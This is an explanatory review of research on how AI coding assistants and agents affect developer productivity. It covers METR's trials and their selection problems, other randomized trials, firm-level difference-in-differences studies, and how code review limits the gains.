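Some developers also told METR that they picked tasks that suited agents, and some noticed that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The trial measured time, so it missed these differences in value. If a task takes an hour with or without AI, but the developer also produces a good set of tests when using AI, the change in completion time is zero although the work is worth more. If the code were worse, the work would be worth less, and the change would still be zero.

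### Differences between tasks and developers

METR released the data, and an outside reanalysis looked for tasks and people with larger time savings. It estimated that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

That is some further evidence, though weak, that developers can tell where AI will help, and so that withholding tasks biases the result. The analyst first tried using the forecast saving itself, got odd results, and settled on the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. Trying several cutoffs and keeping a favorable one tends to exaggerate a pattern. A task must also take more than an hour without AI to save an hour, so the cutoff selects long tasks, and the difference could be related to their length. The analysis gives no confidence intervals.

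The reanalysis compared developers using a mixed-effects model, a hierarchical model of the kind Reinhart suggested for the first trial. The model pulls individual estimates toward the group average, especially for people with few tasks. This helps avoid mistaking one person's chance results for a real effect, but it can also hide real differences between people. The model estimated an average saving of 7%, with a largest saving of 25% for any developer.

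The analyst then roughly adjusted for the missing data, assuming that half of the developers and half of the tasks were absent. The analyst assigned missing tasks a saving about seven percentage points higher, the difference between the two groups of tasks above, and missing developers the saving of the person who gained most. Averaging these figures raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

These assumptions deliberately favor a large saving, and the figure illustrates how selection could matter; it is not a corrected result. The share of missing tasks, set here at half, is a guess, because the survey did not measure it. Yet the adjustment could also be too small, because its numbers come from people who were willing to work without AI, on tasks they were willing to do without it. If some of the missing tasks would take two hours with AI instead of 20 without it, a saving of 90%, the observed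 data would not show it.

### Other ways to measure the effect

METR set out six alternatives in February 2026. Three still use some form of experiment, and each of these solves part of the selection problem but has drawbacks.

The simplest solution is to run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay participants more. People who would never give up AI for months might do so for a few days, so fewer of them should refuse to take part, withhold tasks or leave work unfinished. But few large jobs can be done in a few days, and people may behave differently in a short, well-paid experiment than in an ordinary week.

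METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Once assigned to a group, developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks. Those in the AI group could organize all of their work around the tool, which is difficult when AI use is assigned task by task. But the other group would have to give up AI completely, so METR expects even more people to refuse to take part.

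Randomizing developers also makes the estimate less precise. Differences in their natural speed mostly canceled out when each developer worked in both conditions, but now they don't. Suppose developers' typical times on the same work vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, so someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 1.65 times as long. Splitting 57 such people into two groups gives a standard error of about 0.13, however many tasks each person does. If AI had no effect, the 95% interval for the change in completion time would typically run from about −23% to +30%. Adjusting for each person's earlier speed would narrow the interval, but the trial would still need many more people to detect a modest effect.

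Giving everyone the same task removes the choice of task and makes the results easy to compare, because nobody has harder work than anyone else. But the first two trials were valuable partly because people worked on projects they knew, which a fixed task usually prevents. People also learn from doing a task once, so researchers generally need a separate group for each condition. That brings back the problem of differences between people, and those who dislike working without AI can still decline to join.

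The other three options do not require anyone to give up AI. METR can study records of AI use, such as commits on GitHub, the main website for hosting open-source code. Claude Code was writing roughly 4% of those commits at the time. METR can also examine transcripts of work with agents. In a study from the same month, listed in METR's *Notas de investigación* (research notes), Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Records like these include the enthusiasts who avoid trials, but they cannot show what the same people would have done without AI. Someone may ask an agent for a program they would never have bothered to write by hand, so the hours it would have taken are not hours saved.

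Questionnaires reach heavy users as well, though the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed. METR hopes that careful questions and records of how people spend their time can help, and its survey (METR, 2026) has separate questions about speed and the value of the work. The last option, testing agents on tasks by themselves, does not require volunteers to work without AI, but it leaves out the time people spend instructing the agent and repairing its output.

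### A pilot comparing two models

On 30 November 2026, METR published a pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. It used the fixed-task design but let everyone work with AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud had participants spend their eight hours of active time making a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data, run faster.

The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, an uplift of 1.8 at that level of performance. This does not mean that its final script ran 1.8 times faster than the other group's. The easiest improvements often come first in optimization work, so the remaining 3.6 hours might add a lot or very little. The ratio could also be different for a lower target, such as the level the Opus 4.6 group had reached after two hours.

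The design avoids the second trial's worst problems. Nobody had to work without AI, so people who depend on it had much less reason to stay away. Participants also could not withhold the tasks best suited to AI, because there was only one task. Counting active time also helps measure work with agents that run unattended, though participants still have to decide what counts as working while they wait.

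The drawback is that the pilot cannot measure how much AI helps compared with no AI. Suppose people using Opus 4.6 were 16% slower at this task than people working unaided, equivalent to the 19% increase in time in the first trial. Their uplift over no AI would be 0.84, and Fable 5's would be 0.84 × 1.8, or about 1.5. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed instead, Fable 5's uplift would be 3.6. The ratio between the two models would be 1.8 in both cases. These calculations also assume that unaided people would eventually reach the same level of performance, which some might never do on a hard optimization problem.

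Researchers could still measure how quickly the tools are improving by comparing each new model with the one before and multiplying the uplifts together, provided that the task and the participants stayed similar. But they would need at least one comparison against people working unaided to know how much the tools help overall.

The task limits how widely the 1.8 applies. It had a clear goal and a result that a computer could measure, so it was more like a benchmark task than like maintaining an old software project with unwritten rules. The advantage might also be larger or smaller for people with different skills, or with a different program to speed up. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts and does not necessarily represent the organization's view. The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that Fable 5 makes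 researchers 1.8 times faster in general.

A US export-control order allowed a comparison in ordinary work when it cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Most of the affected Claude Code users fell back on Opus 4.8 until access returned on 1 July. *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, describes how Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than a researcher change people's circumstances. Developers lost the model whether or not they would have volunteered to give it up.

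Hua compared 297 affected developers with 8,908 others on the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied five model upgrades in 2026, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. Weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4%, which was within the range of chance. For these upgrades, developers chose when to switch models, so selection could have influenced the result.

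These findings do not contradict METR's pilot. The two studies used different older models, and Hua did not measure working time. A developer who finishes a change in half the time may merge the same share of changes and spend the time saved on something else. Merging is also a weak sign of quality in this study, because developers merged about 95% of the changes themselves and 90% had no approval from another account. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model that helped write them, so the developers in the study may be unusual.

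Hua suggests that the older model may already have been good enough for the tasks developers gave it. In that case, a better model would make little difference to their merged work until they tried something harder. METR's participants had eight hours to make one program as fast as they could, which left much more room for the better model to help.

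## Other randomized trials of AI coding tools

METR found a 19% slowdown, but most earlier randomized trials had found that AI helped. One reported that it cut the time taken by more than half. However, those trials used different tools on different kinds of work, and the largest counted finished code changes instead of measuring time.

### The early trials, 2022 to 2024

These trials took place before developers commonly used coding agents. In spring 2022, 95 professional programmers tried to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as they could. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, so a 60-minute job would take about 27 minutes. The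 two groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished, according to *Dear Diary* (2024), a later trial that reviews the experiment.

The task, writing a simple web server, suited the tool because it is a common programming exercise and participants did not have to fit their code into an existing project or get it past a reviewer.

Google's trial used a task closer to company work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis et al., 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same task with or without the company's AI tools. Those with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German team lead's survey of the evidence, gives the unadjusted averages as 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, or about 16% less time with AI. Thomas also notes that the Google researchers called their confidence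 interval large and warned against applying a result from one task to everyday practice.

The largest of the early trials took place during developers' ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave some developers Copilot before the rest. Microsoft and Accenture chose these developers at random, while the manufacturer randomized the dates on which all its developers got access (InfoQ, 2024). At the time, Copilot ran on GPT-3.5 and mainly completed code. The companies designed and ran the experiments, and outside economists analyzed the data with two Microsoft researchers.

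*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 4,867 developers at three firms. Those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks, measured by weekly pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about +6% to +46%. Thomas notes that the effect was clearly larger than its uncertainty only at Microsoft.

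The 26% is an effect of *using* Copilot, but the companies could only randomize *access* to it. Economists usually estimate the effect of use by dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in use. If output rises by 10% in the group with access and half of that group uses the tool, the gain per user is 20%, provided that access does not affect the other half's output. METR's 19% slowdown is an effect of access, so it is not quite the same kind of estimate as the 26%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper led by Cui, which estimated that access raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

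*Dear Diary* found no such gain. It followed 106 developers at a large software company for three weeks, including some who were new to Copilot, some who had no access and some who had already used it for a while. Thomas reports no change in recorded activity, measured by code changes, pull requests and time, yet 84% of developers described positive changes in their daily work. This is weak evidence against an effect, because even Cui and colleagues, with more than 40 times as many developers, had an interval 40 percentage points wide.

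### Learning an unfamiliar library

In a 2026 trial, Shen and Tamkin measured both speed and learning. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to write code with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. None had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to each task. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on the library.

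Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the AI group took about 23 minutes on the task and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The overall gap was 17 percentage points, so the AI group got about a quarter fewer marks, though summaries often describe its score as "17% lower".

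The assistant could do the whole task but saved little time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, PPC Land reports. Participants who had the AI write the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as well as the group without AI. Those who relied on it to find and fix their errors were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%.

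These comparisons are weak evidence because about 26 people in the AI group fell into six patterns of use, leaving only a handful in each. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also points out that participants chose their own patterns. Someone who asks about concepts may be a more curious or more able programmer, and might have done well on the quiz anyway.

A blog post, SICPers' *Opinionated Read*, notes that participants with one to three years of Python experience finished much faster with AI, and that their quiz scores were not significantly lower. This is consistent with AI saving beginners the most time. It doesn't show that they learned as much with AI as without it, because a real loss could easily go undetected in a subgroup of a small trial.

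### Trials of coding agents in 2026

Apart from METR's own work, the strongest randomized trial of coding agents published in 2026 was *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which also looked at understanding. Computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. The researchers recruited 59 students from two US colleges and kept 54 after dropping those who failed attention checks. On average, the students had about five years of coding experience and a little over a year of coding with AI.

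Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and showed each change for approval. The other was a chatbot that could not see the code, answered only questions about syntax and gave generic snippets of at most five lines. They chose this limited chatbot over a group with no AI partly because people in such groups often break the rules and use ChatGPT. The trial therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing most of it oneself.

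Students had 50 minutes and did not know a test would follow. An AI judge scored their websites against 15 hidden rules, and its scores agreed closely with a human's on a sample. Agent users finished sooner and met more rules than chatbot users. Among chatbot users, stronger programmers did better than weaker ones, but nearly all agent users scored highly.

Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted, seeing only short excerpts of it. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what would happen if a particular line changed. Agent users did much worse, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Because the students were randomly assigned, the agent probably caused the difference, at least for these students and this task.

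The last part of the trial is harder to interpret. Students had 20 minutes to add features to their own code, and everyone had to use the chatbot. Former agent users scored slightly higher because they started with better websites. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first websites were equally good, the agent users did worse, which suggests that poor understanding held them back. But chatbot users had needed real skill to score highly on the first website and agent users had not, so students with equal scores may have differed in ability. The analysis adjusts for scores on a 12-question skills quiz, which probably removes only part of that difference.

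Students who pasted the task description into the prompt or automatically accepted changes understood their code less well. As with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, nobody assigned these habits at random. The trial also used a small game and a model from 2025, so it gives little idea of how much time a current agent saves a professional. It does suggest that relying on AI may weaken understanding, which completion time doesn't measure. In METR's first trial, the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and people who let an agent write most of a project may never reach that level of knowledge.

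A far larger trial took place in August 2026 at the Indian sites of a major IT services firm. Its registry entry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), gives the design and hypotheses but no results. The Stanford researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to one of three conditions and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group of 849 had no AI. The others used GitHub Copilot, either with only Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest current model, or with the larger Sonnet and Opus as well. Each person with AI had $100 of credit for each half of the day, which is probably enough for much more than autocomplete.

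Participants had two 3.5-hour sessions, each with seven programming tasks. They added features to an internal application whose code had never been public, so neither they nor the models could have seen it before. Hidden tests graded the work. In one session, the tasks came as formal specifications. In the other, participants had to work out the same requirements by interviewing a colleague who was not a programmer. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less in the interview session. If so, the trial will have directly measured one part of the realism gap, because benchmark tasks usually come with clear written instructions.

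The design addresses several problems in METR's second trial, where many developers refused to work without AI or withheld tasks. The firm removed everyone's AI tools without warning, and participants learned which condition they were in only when they logged in. They could not stay home to avoid the no-AI group, and they had no tasks to withhold. They could still give up after starting. Unattempted tasks score zero, so if people in the no-AI group became discouraged and gave up, AI would look more useful than it was.

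On the other hand, the researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve from the written specification at the first attempt. AI would presumably save the most work on those tasks, so the trial may understate the benefit across a normal mix of jobs. The sample also includes about 2,550 employees from areas such as sales. None of them worked without AI, and the analysis sets their unaided score to zero, so the comparison with no AI is an experiment only for the technical staff.

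### Why the estimates differ

The table sets the trials that had a no-AI group beside METR's first one.

| Trial | People | Work | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 95 | One set task, new code | Time | −55.8% |
| Google, 2024 | 96 | One set task | Time | About 21% faster |
| Three firms, 2022–23 | 4,867 | Their own jobs | Weekly pull requests | +26% (+6% to +46%) |
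| *Dear Diary*, 2024 | 106 | Their own jobs | Recorded activity | No change found |
| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | 52 | Set tasks, new library | Time | About −8%, not significant |
| METR, 2025 | 16 | Their own tasks, familiar code | Time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

The kind of task is the best-supported explanation for why results differ between studies. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomized. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between the averages with and without AI divided by the spread of individual results. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the true effect in the last two settings could easily be zero. Setting accounted for about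 36% of the variation between studies.

That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Set tasks in the laboratory tend to be short, clearly described and free of old code, and any of these features could help the AI. Shen and Tamkin's result shows that a set task does not guarantee a large gain.

Experience probably matters too. In the three-firm experiments, output rose by 27% to 39% among junior or newly hired developers and by 8% to 13% among senior ones, according to MIT Sloan. Less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool. But senior developers still gained, so experience alone would not explain the slowdown METR found. At Google, developers who spent more of their day coding seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference was not significant. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect of experience across studies, but they had few studies to compare.

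Experience with AI differs from experience with the work. In a small industrial comparison, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers finished 4 of 21 tasks with an agent and 14 of 21 without it. The developer who rarely or never used AI finished no tasks with the agent on either day of testing, and the most experienced robotics engineer finished none with it on the second day.

Familiarity with the code may reduce the benefit of AI, but it does not predict a trial's result by itself. It helps to explain why the results of METR's trial and the GitHub experiment differed, since the GitHub experiment involved no existing code. Within METR's trial, AI also slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. But developers at Microsoft and Accenture presumably knew much of their employers' code, and their output still rose. Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's trial was new to the library,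 yet AI saved them little time.

Better models do not explain the pattern either. The GPT-3.5 version of Copilot was much weaker than the models METR's developers used, yet its users showed a gain. How people use the tool could matter more. Rejecting an autocomplete suggestion takes a moment, while a long edit from a chat window or an agent takes time to read and may need repairs. No trial has isolated this effect. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) gave 20 experienced Copilot users both Copilot and an agent, but it had no condition without AI, so it can only compare the two tools with each other. Maier and colleagues found that the average effect held steady as they added newer studies, but their data end in 2025 and do not cover current agents.

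The sponsors of the most favorable trials had products to sell. Several of the researchers who ran the 2022 experiment worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and Google tested its own tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub's 55%. In the meta-analysis, studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.089). Commercial interest does not fully explain the results, however, because Anthropic also sells coding tools and published a trial that found no clear gain in speed and a loss of understanding.

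### More pull requests without faster work

Some of the disagreement comes from what the trials counted. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used about five of them. Even within the three-firm experiments, the size of the increase depended on the indicator. Pull requests rose by 26%, commits by about 14%, and the number of times developers compiled their code by about 38%.

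If developers worked the same hours and pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26% more pull requests would mean spending about 21% less time on each, but neither condition is certain to hold. Suppose a developer codes for 40 hours a week and finishes four ten-hour jobs, each ending in one pull request. The table shows two ways AI could raise the number of pull requests to five.

| | Without AI | With AI: one job split in two | With AI: jobs overlap |
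|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs finished per week | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hours from start to finish of a job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's own hours per job | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In the middle column, the AI makes it easy to write extra tests, and the developer submits the tests for one job separately. This raises the count by 25%, but no work gets done sooner. In the last column, an agent works alone for two of the ten hours while the developer starts something else. No single job finishes earlier, but there is a real gain because the developer completes an extra job each week.

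The number of pull requests is the same in both cases. METR defines each job before random assignment, which reveals the split, but its method would also miss the gain from overlapping jobs if developers reported all ten hours. Neither measure is enough when the delay comes after the code is written. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that code reviews took longer once firms adopted agents, so a developer can write a change faster and still wait just as long for a colleague to approve it.

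## Activity records from software firms

Chen and Stratton found longer code reviews without running a trial, using records that software companies already keep of code changes, reviews, finished tasks and meetings. These records include the heavy AI users who stay away from experiments, and they cover work past coding, through to release. But firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, so researchers need a substitute for random assignment.

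### Later adopters as the control group

A difference-in-differences design estimates the effect of an AI tool by taking the change in how much code developers submit at a firm that adopted the tool and subtracting the change over the same period at a firm that did not. The change at the adopting firm alone may include growth that would have happened anyway. A comparison of the two firms only after adoption may reflect a difference in productivity that already existed.

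Say that firm A adopts an agent in January, and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 in the fall to 130 in the spring. At firm B, which has no agent yet, they rise from 80 to 90:

$$\text{effect} = (130 - 100) - (90 - 80) = 20$$

The estimated effect is 20 pull requests a month, or 20% of A's starting level. B's lower starting level does not affect the estimate. The estimate is right only if A would also have gained 10 pull requests without the agent. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can test it directly because A had the agent that spring.

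When most firms eventually adopt an agent, few remain as a permanent control group, so a staggered design uses each firm as a comparison until it adopts. For example, if firm A adopts before firm B, and B adopts in July, researchers can compare A with B using B's records up to June. They then measure B's gain against firms that adopt later or never do. They repeat this for every adoption date and average the results.

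Firms that already use an agent make a poor comparison for firms that have just adopted it, because their staff may still be learning. Suppose firm A adopted the agent earlier and firm B adopts it in July. If the agent then adds 15 pull requests a month at B, while practice with it adds another 10 at A, subtracting A's change from B's gives an effect of 5 instead of 15. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of Cursor in open-source projects, avoids this problem by comparing early adopters with projects that adopted later or not at all.

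The timing of adoption can still bias the result. A firm that has just raised money may buy AI tools and start bigger projects in the same month, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. Developers at the comparison firms may also use AI on their own, which would make the tools look less effective. Researchers usually check whether early and late adopters followed parallel trends before the first adoption. This check can reveal that a firm was already growing faster, but it can't detect a change that coincided with adoption, such as a reorganization.

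### Coding output and finished work at 718 firms

The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, involving some 700,000 workers at 718 firms. The firms are customers of Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. Its records combine coding activity, personnel data, calendars, tasks from trackers such as Jira, and use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

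Chen and Stratton defend the parallel trends assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. A firm typically gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot. The time this takes varies a lot between firms, plausibly for reasons unrelated to their growth. The argument is reasonable, but a firm trying to grow quickly might also speed up its legal approval.

The paper separates agents from assistants, which only suggest code as the developer types or answer questions in a chat window. A newer version, dated 14 November, extends the data to August 2026. The last column shows its results for agents, which Woodruff (2026) summarizes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

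| Measure | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

An issue in Jira is a single task, and it counts as resolved once its code is in production. Chen and Stratton also counted epics, which are whole projects or features, and again found no significant rise. For agents, the August estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, which is about half the increase in pull requests. A 12% increase would still be valuable to a firm, so the result does not prove that agents achieved nothing.

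Chen and Stratton checked one possible explanation, that developers with AI took on bigger issues, by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

Employment didn't change measurably either. For agents, the August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, as counted on LinkedIn. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% would fit the data.

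The November estimate of 13.7% for resolved issues is higher than the August ceiling. The effect may have grown, since agents improved between March and August 2026 and firms had more time to learn to use them. But the sample also changed. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode about the paper from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, puts it at 720,542 developers at 655 firms, 63 fewer firms than in August. Either way, finished work now seems to grow a little over a third as much as pull requests, whereas earlier versions of the paper found no clear growth in finished work. Jellyfish had described a preliminary version, with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, as finding no significant increase in features shipped.

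### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output mainly to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that after firms adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and received 35% more comments. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% to about 25%.

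By these figures, a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests a month would submit 123 with agents. Reviewers would send back about 31, up from 13. The number that pass without requested changes would rise by only 6%, from 87 to about 92. Developers can revise the others and merge them later, so finished work may rise by more than 6%, but each revision takes both developer and reviewer time.

The total number of comments rose by about two thirds, because there were more pull requests and more comments on each. Firms responded by having more people review code, which raised the share of workers who did so by 14%. If staff numbers stayed the same, each reviewer would still be writing almost 50% more comments than before. The total and per-reviewer increases are rough estimates based on averages.

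Faster coding can only shorten the part of a job spent on coding. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that writing and testing code takes about 25% to 35% of the development cycle. The table shows a feature that takes 40 working hours, with 30% of the time spent on coding and an assumed 10% on review.

| Stage | Without AI | Coding twice as fast | Reviews also 49% longer |
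|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Review | 4 hours | 4 hours | about 6 hours |
| Everything else | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 34 hours | about 36 hours |
| Time saved | – | 15% | about 10% |

Doubling the speed of coding saves 15% of total time, and longer reviews cancel about a third of that saving. If review had originally taken 20% of the time, the saving would shrink to about 5%, and at around 31% it would disappear. Even an agent that wrote the code instantly would save at most 30%. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who codes twice as fast still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues.

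Waiting for review need not reduce a firm's output if developers work on something else, but output stops growing when reviewers have no time left. If a team's reviewers can handle 20 pull requests a week and agents help its developers submit 25, the team will still merge 20 and the queue will grow by five a week. A junior engineer described an extreme case to Chen and Stratton. Only one senior engineer was allowed to approve changes on a project, and that person could look at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

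Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. AI had not taken over much of the reviewing either. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

The November version also estimates that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. In a firm that used to spend three hours coding for every hour of review, the extra reviewing would use up nearly two thirds of the time saved on coding.

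### Worse code or stricter reviewers?

Lines of code and pull requests rose by similar amounts, and the average size of a pull request didn't change significantly, so reviewers were not simply reading longer changes. Pipeline Mag infers that agents produce drafts that need more repair. Chen and Stratton's model also allows for AI to change the quality of code as well as the amount.

Stricter rules could have the same effect. The junior engineer also described a new requirement for senior approval of AI-generated code, which the company introduced after AI-written commits caused outages. Such a rule makes reviews longer even when the code is no worse. Because the rule arrives along with the agents, a difference-in-differences estimate of the agents' effect also includes the effect of the rule.

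Woodruff writes that the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. The code may have been no worse, or reviewers may have caught worse code before its release. Woodruff also cautions that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages.

Better agents could ease the review bottleneck if it comes from poor drafts, but if it comes from a firm's own rule, the firm would have to relax that rule. Chen and Stratton simulated slow and fast progress in reviewing. Woodruff gives the results as a 57.8% rise in software output by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. Such a long projection depends heavily on the model, but the large difference between the two figures follows from the same arithmetic as in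 the table above.

### Individual developers on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied individual developers and found much larger gains in coding and a similar loss between coding and release. The study combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's internal records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Using an earlier comparison group reduces the problem that many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, but anything else that changed on GitHub during the year could affect the estimate.

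People also tend to try a new tool when they start a busy stretch of work, so their activity would rise even if the tool were useless. To limit this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched adopters with developers who had been similarly active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, as a placebo test, and found no sign that the activity of adopters and their matches had followed different trends before adoption.

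Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, pull requests rose by about 150%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. In a simple version with equal weights,

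$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage, *H* is the human effort at this one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. The study estimates σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1 and AI doubles *X*, then *Y* rises by 21%. Passing that gain through a second stage of the same kind leaves 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the first stage by only 26%, because people would still have to do their part.

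The GitHub study found far larger effects on commits than Chen and Stratton's 20%, partly because the two studies define adoption differently. Chen and Stratton treat a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool, which they suggest is why their estimates are at the low end. The effects in the GitHub study were also larger among less active developers, who can double a small number of commits fairly easily.

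### Merged changes and code quality

Studies that count merged pull requests give results closer to Chen and Stratton's. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that run in a terminal. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted all four months of the study, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. Selection is harder to rule out, because engineers took up the tools largely through their social networks, and the more active coders were more likely to keep using them.

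LeadDev reports that in a University of Chicago study by Suproteem Sarkar, organizations that made the Cursor editor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests. The rates at which developers fixed or reverted changes did not get worse. However, the study compared 24 organizations with the agent to only eight without it, so one or two unusual companies could have changed the result considerably.

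*Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that Cursor sped up development in open-source projects in the short term but made the code more complex in the long term. The comparison projects probably included code from older AI tools, so the estimates measure what Cursor added to existing practice, not the effect of AI as a whole.

The two Cursor studies can both be right about quality, because a team reverts a change when it breaks something, while complex code may work well and still be hard to modify a year later. In all of these studies, agents increased the amount of code. The rise of 23% to 39% in pull requests at companies is similar to the gain in the three-firm randomized experiments with Copilot, although the tools and the kinds of estimate differ. The results differ more on how much of the increase becomes useful software.

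### What activity counts miss

Fixing a typo and building a payment system can each count as one resolved issue. Chen and Stratton's check on predicted length would detect a shift toward bigger tasks, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in value. Jellyfish suggests that many companies use AI mainly for low-risk work such as old bugs and maintenance. If so, even a real rise in resolved issues could add little for customers. Counting output can also miss improvements such as more thorough testing, which takes time and doesn't add to the number of features.

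Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring value by looking at whether people used the resulting software. More new apps appeared on three of four large marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find good ones. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could be where agents save the most.

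The extra maintenance an agent causes comes later than the time it saves. If an agent saves four hours on a change but leaves code that takes colleagues an extra half hour to maintain every month, the saving is gone after eight months. Savelieva's four months of data would show only the gain. Chen and Stratton's data cover a longer period, but firms adopted agents late in it. Extra maintenance would also appear in the data as commits, pull requests and resolved issues, so a firm could look more productive because its developers were repairing last year's code.

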